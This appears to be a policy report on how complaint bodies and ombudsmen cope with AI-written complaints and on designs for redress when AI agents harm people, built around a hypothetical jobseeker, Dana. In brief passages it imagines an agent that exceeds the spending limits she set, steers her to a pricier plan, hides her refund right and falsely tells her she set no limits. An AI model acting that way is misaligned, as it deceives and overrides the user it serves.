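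The CFPB's own data give only limited support to its claim that its system is "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", a phrase quoted in WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, or 8% of those the CFPB sent them, and a single credit bureau made more than 90% of these returns. Companies also reported giving some non-financial remedy, such as correcting a record, in 37% of cases. A credit bureau may sometimes find it cheaper to change a record than to check it, but the complaints that led to a remedy were probably not all fictitious.

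Even less data is available from New Zealand. The Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), published in October, reports "an increasing number" of complaints that appear to be AI-generated but does not say how many. Its one large figure, 87,000, is the total number of information requests that central government agencies completed in a year, whether or not people used AI to write them.

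The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which covers English councils, received 27,625 complaints in 2025–26, up 33%, according to Local Government Lawyer. The ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* reports rises of 65% for benefits and tax, 46% for housing and 41% for children's services, but only 23% for adult care. AI is probably part of the reason, but if easier writing were the whole explanation, the rise would probably have been more even. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, blames failing services and a loss of public confidence. According to Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, Clarke has also said that more complaints seem to involve AI, which can help people who struggle to express themselves but often makes a case more complex than it needs to be.

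The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales received 4,507 complaints in 2025–26, 27% more than the year before and three times as many as 20 years ago, so some of the growth came long before chatbots. Two Welsh councils have noticed more complaints that people seem to have written with AI. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports the increase in Rhondda Cynon Taf, and *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" in Newport.

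For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen UK complaint bodies. The figures broadly rose, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* announces a research project on the causes. AI's effect on court claims is also unclear. County court claims in England and Wales rose by 30% between the last quarters of 2022 and 2025, but JUSTICE cautions that this is only a correlation and that claims started from a low point after the pandemic.

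*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the widest search for evidence. It covered 2,288 services in 12 countries and identified 84 cases where demand had changed and an official or another credible source blamed AI. Requests had become more complex in 90% of these cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to social courts in Germany ran to over 4,000 pages. The researchers make no claim about how much of the change AI caused. Complexity may appear more often than volume because officials can recognise long AI-written text more easily than a short form that an AI filled in.

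### When an agent makes the complaint

An AI agent could go further than a chatbot and pursue the whole complaint. Schmitz and colleagues list tasks it could take over, such as watching deadlines, chasing replies and keeping a record of the case so that the person doesn't have to explain it again. Some people give up at these points, but software could keep sending reminders.

There is little sign of this happening yet. In almost all of the 84 cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves.

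Companies may also refuse to deal with such agents. Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* describes how businesses use lawsuits and technical barriers against tools that help consumers, and how Amazon has blocked outside shopping agents. Companies sometimes have good reason to be careful, because they shouldn't discuss a customer's account with software the customer never authorised. In 2025, companies returned 63,200 of the CFPB's complaints because an unauthorised third party was involved.

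Keating and Gosling (2026), in *AI in Legal Services*, found that members of the Legal Services Board's public panel were also "deeply uncomfortable" with autonomous legal tools, even when the tools got good results. The study included 60 people at face-to-face events, 40 in an online community and 1,000 in a survey. Participants wanted a minimum guarantee of accuracy, informed consent before any consequential action, some human oversight, protection of their personal information, and redress if a tool caused harm, even a free one.

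They were judging tools that might exist in the next 5 to 15 years, and people who already use AI regularly were more optimistic. An agent that drafted a complaint and waited for approval would meet the consent condition. It should ask again before accepting an offer, because a settlement can end someone's right to claim more.

The problem is harder when the agent that caused the harm also advises on the complaint. Dana would naturally ask her job-search agent about the £45. Its maker earns more if the agent calls the new plan an upgrade, offers a discount and doesn't mention that her bank could refund her. The agent might also mislead her without being designed to. If it had lost track of the limits she set, it could tell her that she had never set any.

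Van Loo argues that the law may need to hold consumers' agents to a duty of loyalty, like the one investment advisers owe their clients. That would give Dana a claim if the agent steered her away from a refund, but she would first have to notice that it had. Researchers could test for such steering by asking several companies' agents how to dispute a charge from their own maker and one from a rival, then comparing the answers.

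### Unmet need or a longer queue?

One view is that people can finally make complaints that were always justified, and that the queue was shorter before only because they had given up. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, points out that governments designed many legal and regulatory routes assuming that few eligible people would use them. The Australian financial study supports this, since more than half of those with a grievance never complained.

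The opposing view is that weak or bloated complaints delay strong ones. *AI-written complaints too long and often wrong, ombudsman says* reports that New Zealand's insurance ombudsman has received complaints of 300 pages. At two minutes a page, reading one takes ten hours before anyone investigates. Local Government Lawyer warns that irrelevant material can hide genuine issues. Schmitz and colleagues found that Germans were challenging more benefit refusals in court, but found no evidence that their chances of success had improved.

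Chatbots can help some people complain while overloading the bodies that hear complaints. The 300-page complaints some people submit also lengthen the wait for those who use chatbots least, which can leave them worse off.

The share of complaints upheld could help show how much of the extra demand is justified. The English local government ombudsman upheld 3,707 of the 4,335 complaints it investigated, or 86%. But it investigated only about a fifth of the complaints it decided, and presumably chose the stronger ones, so this rate may overstate how many complaints are justified. A better test would take random samples of complaints from before and after chatbots became common, and have investigators assess them without knowing the date.

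If the body investigates a fault like Dana's overcharge once and gets everyone refunded, the number of complaints need not matter much. mySociety recommends collective fixes of this kind and warns against treating volume as a measure of public feeling. Peters gives good reason to heed that warning, describing an AI-driven campaign that produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester. An investigator should treat the complaints as a reason to check the company's billing records.

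### What have complaint bodies tried?

Most of these bodies have started by advising people who complain. In its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence*, the Irish Office of the Ombudsman asks people to answer the questions on its web form in their own words, because cases with long AI-written documents generally take longer. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme tells people that they don't need to cite any law and should ask the AI to keep the complaint short. FSCL asks them to leave out AI-written legal argument. This is sensible, since the staff already know the law and need to know what happened.

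The UK Information Commissioner's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* offers public bodies model wording for their websites. Ceredigion council in Wales has changed its complaints policy, according to *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (Wallace, 2026). Peters reports that other councils are considering word limits, or asking residents to explain the problem aloud. A phone call would suit someone who finds writing hard, but not someone who is deaf or can't ring during working hours.

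The CFPB has gone further and now directs people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining. It also plans new identity checks. According to WTOP, it has proposed cutting its complaints team to 40% below its size at the start of 2025. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, called the redirection "an effort to stifle complaints". However, many ombudsmen have a similar rule.

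Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had made access harder in 17% of their cases, for example by blocking some submissions. Such measures work quickly, but they mostly deter people who are poor or less confident online. Charging only professional representatives, as Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service does, avoids this problem but doesn't reduce the number of long complaints from people who have no representative.

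Governments introduced their own AI tools in 25% of the cases, usually for a single step. South Australia's energy and water ombudsman, EWOSA, uses AI while people fill in the complaint form, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. The software asks follow-up questions where an answer is unclear, so staff should get the facts they need without pages of legal argument. If a form like this asked Dana who had arranged her trial shift, her answer might also reveal the connection she had missed.

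## What would a redress system for harm by AI agents look like?

Better questions would help Dana only if her answers reached someone with the power to act on them. Since 2022, several groups have proposed a body for this, though they disagree about what it should do.

### The proposals so far

*AI's Redress Problem* (Ogunleye, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommended ways for governments and companies to give people harmed by AI a route to redress. The Nashua Telegraph's *Artificial Intelligence's Redress Problem* (2023) says that governments working on AI rules had largely left redress out. According to Nextgov's *Make AI Accountable by Adding Redress Tools, Researchers Say*, the Berkeley proposal would let anyone harmed by an AI system sue or complain to the agency that oversees the system. An ombudsman would act as an "independent arbiter" and keep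 a public record of incidents. Consumer groups and researchers could also bring cases, because they had uncovered most of the harmful systems found in recent years.

In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government to pilot an AI ombudsman. The ombudsman would be a single point of contact for people complaining as citizens, consumers or workers. It would help to resolve complaints, send people to a regulator where it could not, and tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting.

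The institute had commissioned the law firm AWO to give a legal opinion on three hypothetical cases. AWO thought redress was practical for a faulty mortgage assessment, because the Financial Ombudsman Service is free, and for bad advice from a benefits chatbot, because a public ombudsman covers the department. It thought redress was impractical for a worker harmed by shift-management software, who would need to go to a court or tribunal. In these cases, AWO judged redress practical only where an ombudsman existed. The institute lists recruitment and retail among the gaps. Dana's rejection falls under recruitment, and her overcharge falls under retail or close to it.

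The institute also wanted its ombudsman to "represent the individual", a role that is hard to combine with that of Berkeley's independent arbiter. A firm could fairly object if the complainant's own advocate made the binding decision. It would be better for one organisation to help Dana explain her complaint and another to decide it.

Which? wants a single ombudsman in each industry that attracts many complaints, such as aviation and used cars, with compulsory membership and free, binding decisions. Its proposal isn't specific to AI. Which? also suggests fines and public reporting for firms that refuse to cooperate. The government could improve some schemes with powers it already has under a 2024 Act, but Which? thinks a single ombudsman would need new legislation.

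In the newest proposal, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published on 14 September, MPs and peers call for an AI Bill and a single independent AI regulator. The regulator would be "the central point of contact for raising concerns" about AI. The announcement lists powers to set codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing, but none of these would return Dana's £30. Eleven days earlier, campaigners at Open Rights Group had called for a similar watchdog that could block AI systems and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

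The Bill would place heavier duties on riskier systems. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee gives shopping as an example of a low-risk use. Sorting systems by risk may be right for testing rules, but it would be a poor way to decide who can complain. An agent that takes £30 from each of 200,000 people is low-risk for each person but takes £6 million in total.

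### What did the government say?

The government has not agreed to any of this. Its answer to the committee was due by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed "with no commitments". Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), written on 17 November and posted on 1 December, says the government had not replied at all. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a response came three days after the letter was written and emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

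That fits what ministers had said before. In evidence to the committee, published by UK Parliament, the government's starting point was that existing liability law applies in the same way whether or not a technology is AI. This is mostly true, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell which law to use or which regulator to approach.

On 18 November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, named "liability and redress" as one of ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Twelve days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent checks on developers, and AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). None of these covers redress for people harmed by AI. Burnham wants international agreement first, and Business Quarter found no timetable for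 a British AI Bill.

So Britain has no AI ombudsman, not even a pilot, and no official plan for one.

### Three ways to build it

The proposals suggest three designs. Britain could create an AI ombudsman that decides complaints about AI in any industry. It could leave the existing bodies as they are and add a single entry point that passes complaints on to them. Or it could strengthen the ombudsmen for particular industries and create new ones for industries that have none.

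| | New AI ombudsman | Single entry point | Stronger sector ombudsmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Any industry, but only if AI was involved | Accepts anything, but adds no powers to the bodies behind it | Covers a firm's conduct with or without AI, but splits harms that cross industries |
| Expertise | Strong on software, weaker on employment, injuries and so on | Uses existing specialists, who would need technical help | Strong on the industry, but each ombudsman needs its own technical staff |
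| Cost | High, with a full staff of investigators | Low for the entry point, but more work for the bodies behind it | Medium to high, mostly paid by firms |
| Speed | Years to set up | Could start before any new law, but each part moves at its own body's pace | Quick where a scheme exists, slow where Parliament has to create one |
| Cross-border reach | Depends on powers Parliament gives it | Only what each body already has | Best where firms need a licence to trade |
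| Risk of one more door | High | Low if it carries the file, high if it only gives directions | Low for one loss, high for several |

With an AI ombudsman, a person would need to remember only one name, but they would have to know that AI was involved, which is often the hardest thing for a harmed person to find out. If the ombudsman turned away cases without AI, staff would have to investigate each complaint to decide whether it was eligible. If it accepted every complaint, it would become an ombudsman for most of the economy, since so many firms now use AI somewhere.

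Dana would also find it odd that she could go to the AI ombudsman if an agent moved her to the £45 plan but had to go somewhere else if a clerk did, since her loss is the same in both cases.

Sector ombudsmen avoid this because they ask what the firm did, not how it did it. They have the best record of the three, and the Financial Ombudsman Service could already handle complaints about a bank's AI agent. But they suit a person with one problem from one firm. Dana's four losses involve a job-search company and two employers, and no single sector covers them all.

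The single entry point is designed for someone like her. It would also be the cheapest option to start, but it would save less than it appears to. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, and regulators name a lack of resources as their main difficulty. If the entry point worked well, it would send them more complaints, and they would need money to handle them.

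Its other weakness is that it can only refer Dana to existing bodies. No ombudsman covers job-search apps, so it would have nowhere new to send her £30 complaint. Britain would probably do best to build the entry point first, then use what it learns to decide where a new compulsory ombudsman is most needed. Companies whose agents spend consumers' money would be a sensible place to start. A small team shared by all the bodies could provide the technical knowledge that is the main attraction of an AI ombudsman.

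Adding complaint routes is easier than connecting them, as the EU is finding. In September its AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened three separate routes, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Only the whistleblower route accepts anonymous reports. The other two require people to identify themselves so that officials can assess whether they have standing, meaning a right to complain. An ordinary user has to choose a route before explaining what went wrong, though there may be good legal reasons for each rule.

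### What the system would need

Eight features would determine whether a redress system worked, whichever design Britain chose. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from complaints that did not involve AI agents.

| Feature | Main finding behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Intake in plain words | Only a tenth to a quarter of people see their problem as legal when it begins | Indirect |
| Transfer of the file | People became less likely to turn up each time an adviser sent them on | Indirect |
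| Notice that an agent acted | Experts think few jobseekers sue partly because they don't know an employer used AI | Indirect |
| Duty to keep and disclose logs | Appeals Centre Europe made 72% of its decisions without reviewing the post | Strong for disclosure, absent for how long to keep logs |
| Compulsory membership | Traders agreed to use a dispute body in only 2% of complaints on the EU's platform | Strong |
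| Binding awards | The outcome matched one body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta | Strong |
| Pooled complaint data | Australia's financial ombudsman finds shared faults among its own complaints, but nobody has tested this across several bodies | Indirect |
| Refunds to everyone affected | 67% of people cash a cheque sent without a claim form, while about 4% claim from an average settlement | Strong |

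With plain-language intake, Dana describes what happened and someone else works out the law. By contrast, Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, has drafted a complaint form for Article 85 of the EU's AI Act that would ask people to list the articles the company had infringed, "for example: articles 5, 9, 13, 26", and to send the form by certified email. A lawyer could do that, but Dana needs a form that asks what happened, whether an app did it for her and what she wants now. She should also be able to answer by phone or at Citizens Advice, which people use whether or not they see a problem as legal.

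To transfer a case properly, the entry point has to keep it until another body accepts it. The receiving body might get five working days to accept or explain why not. If it refuses, the entry point tries elsewhere, and Dana doesn't have to do anything. Her first report should also count as the start of every claim, so that she doesn't miss the deadline for one claim while waiting for an answer on another. Parliament would have to change the law for that, though it has already accepted the principle for employment disputes, where the time limit for a claim is paused while Acas tries to settle the dispute.

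The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants organisations to state when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and to explain what it is for. Such notices are easy to require, but if they appeared on every page of every website, people would soon click past them, as they do with cookie notices. A notice would be more useful at the moment someone loses something. For example, a rejection email could end with "Software scored this application" and a link for asking a person to look again, and a receipt could show that an agent made the purchase.

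Companies would have to keep logs long enough for people to discover the harm. The six months in the EU's rules is too short for injuries, because victims have three years to sue. But Dana's log contains her health history, and keeping millions of such logs for years creates a risk of leaks. One compromise would be to keep all logs for a year, and to keep the relevant ones longer as soon as anyone complains. There is no research on whether a year is enough.

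A company also needs a reason to keep the log. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposes a "reverse burden of proof" for people who suffer discrimination by an algorithm, so that the company would have to prove that it had treated them lawfully. British law already does something like this once a claimant has facts that suggest discrimination, but a claimant may need the log to get those facts. A narrower rule would cover that gap by having the decision-maker assume that a log supports the complainant if the company had a duty to keep it and cannot produce it.

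Membership of an ombudsman scheme can't depend on a licence, because most companies that sell agents don't need one. Parliament could instead require any business to join if it offers people in Britain an agent that can spend their money, sign contracts or apply for things in their name. The ombudsman's decisions would bind the company if the customer accepted them, and a county court could enforce them. Sweden relies on bad publicity instead, which would matter less to the company behind a little-known app.

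Complaint bodies can pool data without merging. In October, 28 Belgian ombudsman services jointly warned that people trapped by chatbots and rigid websites often give up on their rights, according to The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026). Together they had received more than 117,000 questions and complaints in a year, nearly 10,000 more than the year before. To find a fault like the one in Dana's agent, each body would also have to record the company, the agent, its version and the date in the same way. The combined records might then show that a few dozen payment disputes, a handful of privacy complaints and two injuries all began in the same week, after the same update.

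Berkeley's public record of incidents would let outsiders look for such patterns too. It should probably contain only complaints that someone has checked, because a rival could otherwise fill it with false ones.

Finally, whoever finds a fault that affected many people must be able to make the company search its records and repay all of them, including those who never complained. A new ombudsman would need either the CMA's power to order this or a quick way to pass the case to the CMA.

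### Dana's case, from first report to last remedy

Suppose Britain had a single entry point for complaints and required companies to keep and disclose logs, but had not yet created a new ombudsman. Dana contacts the entry point because of her injury, five weeks after her rejection. She writes, "I got hurt on a trial shift and nobody had told them about my condition."

She writes on the form that the app arranged the shift. The next questions are whether the app has done anything else she didn't expect, whether her payments have changed, and whether any employer it applied to has turned her down. She checks her bank statement and finds the £45. She had forgotten about the rejection, which came at two in the morning.

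A caseworker now has one file covering three problems. On the same day, the job-search company and both employers receive notices to preserve their logs. Before sending the file anywhere, the caseworker asks which bodies may see Dana's medical details, because sharing them with six more offices would make the privacy breach worse.

The caseworker starts with the rejection because it has the shortest deadline. They notify Acas for Dana and ask the employer for her data and for a person to review the decision. The employer's reply includes the application it received, with her full health history attached. This is the fourth problem, which Dana didn't know about. The caseworker adds it to the file and sends that part to the ICO.

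The ICO uses its powers to get the job-search company's log, and the shared technical team reads it. The team finds that all the agent's errors came from one fault, losing track of the limits Dana had set. Each body receives the finding, so nobody has to establish it again.

For the overcharge, the caseworker gives Dana a short description of the fault to paste into her bank's dispute form, and the bank returns her £30. The entry point's data show several hundred similar complaints. The CMA opens an investigation and eventually orders the company to refund the other customers on the cards it charged.

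| Loss | What Dana could get without a court | What might still need one |
|---|---|---|
| £30 overcharge | A refund from her bank, then refunds for everyone else through the CMA | Nothing for Dana, though the company could challenge the CMA's order |
| Health history | An order from the ICO to delete it | Compensation, in the county court |
| Rejected application | A review by a person, or a settlement through Acas | Compensation, in an employment tribunal |
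| Injury | Changes to how the second employer runs trial shifts, and perhaps an offer from an insurer | Compensation if the companies dispute the cause or the amount, in the county court |

So Dana might still have two cases to bring, one in the county court and one in a tribunal, the same number a good lawyer would have found without any reform. With the reform, though, she has filled in one form and a bank dispute instead of nine forms, has missed no deadlines, and arrives at both hearings with a log of what happened. She also knows about the privacy breach. Companies that can see the same log have more reason to settle, though some will fight anyway.

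A new ombudsman for consumer agents could resolve the privacy claim without the county court if Parliament let the ombudsman award modest sums for distress. Judges would probably still decide claims about serious injuries and discrimination under any of the three designs.

This scenario is also optimistic, because it assumes that the ICO takes up the case, that the CMA considers £6 million worth pursuing, and that the log is readable. An entry point can deliver a complaint to a regulator but can't make the regulator act on it. That is the strongest practical reason for giving at least some of these complaints to an ombudsman, who has to decide each eligible case.

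### What are the objections?

Some lawyers will say that courts should decide people's rights. Ombudsmen mostly work in private, their decisions don't bind anyone outside the case, and a company can settle the same complaint repeatedly without a ruling that its conduct is unlawful. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026), an American law review article, calls the class action "the law's basic answer" to large numbers of similar claims and predicts that class actions will matter more as AI multiplies harm. Courts have settled questions that no ombudsman did, including whether Robodebt was lawful.

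But very few people ever go to court, so without an ombudsman most would not get a judge's ruling. A reformed system should let customers reject an ombudsman's decision and sue, as the financial ombudsman system does, and let the ombudsman ask a court for a quick ruling when many complaints raise the same legal question. This would preserve people's right to go to court and let judges keep making the law.

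Levies could hurt small firms, particularly the restaurant that rents a booking agent without knowing how it works, and a flat fee would be unfair to them. A charge of 10p per customer would instead cost a restaurant with 3,000 customers £300 a year and Dana's job-search company £20,000. However, £20,000 would pay for only about 17 investigations at the Financial Ombudsman Service's average cost, so the levy would raise enough only if the ombudsman investigates a shared fault once. Case fees should also be charged to the firm responsible for the fault. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. If the defect was in the model, the ombudsman could bill the developer. Under any formula, customers would bear some of the cost through higher prices.

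An easy form will also attract weak complaints, many of them written by chatbots. Good logs would filter these out better than a harder form, which would put off people with valid complaints. If Dana had tapped "upgrade" and forgotten, the log would show it, and a caseworker could close that part of the complaint in minutes and send her the evidence. Some people would not believe the evidence, and a few would complain about how the caseworker handled their case.

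The last objection, that anonymous and foreign agents may escape this system, is the hardest to answer. A foreign company with British customers can owe an award here and not pay it. Parliament could require app shops and card companies to stop dealing with firms that ignore awards. That would be a powerful threat, but it would give a handful of large companies the job of enforcing British decisions against their own customers and sometimes their competitors. It also wouldn't affect an agent that someone runs at home with free software.

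British motor insurers pay into a fund for people hurt by uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund, paid for by a levy on AI developers, could be harder to claim from, because someone attacked in an anonymous blog post may not be able to prove that an agent wrote it, whereas a hit-and-run victim can usually show that a car was involved. Until agents carry identifiers that lead to their owners, the entry point could offer a person in Scott Shambaugh's position little more than help getting the post taken down.
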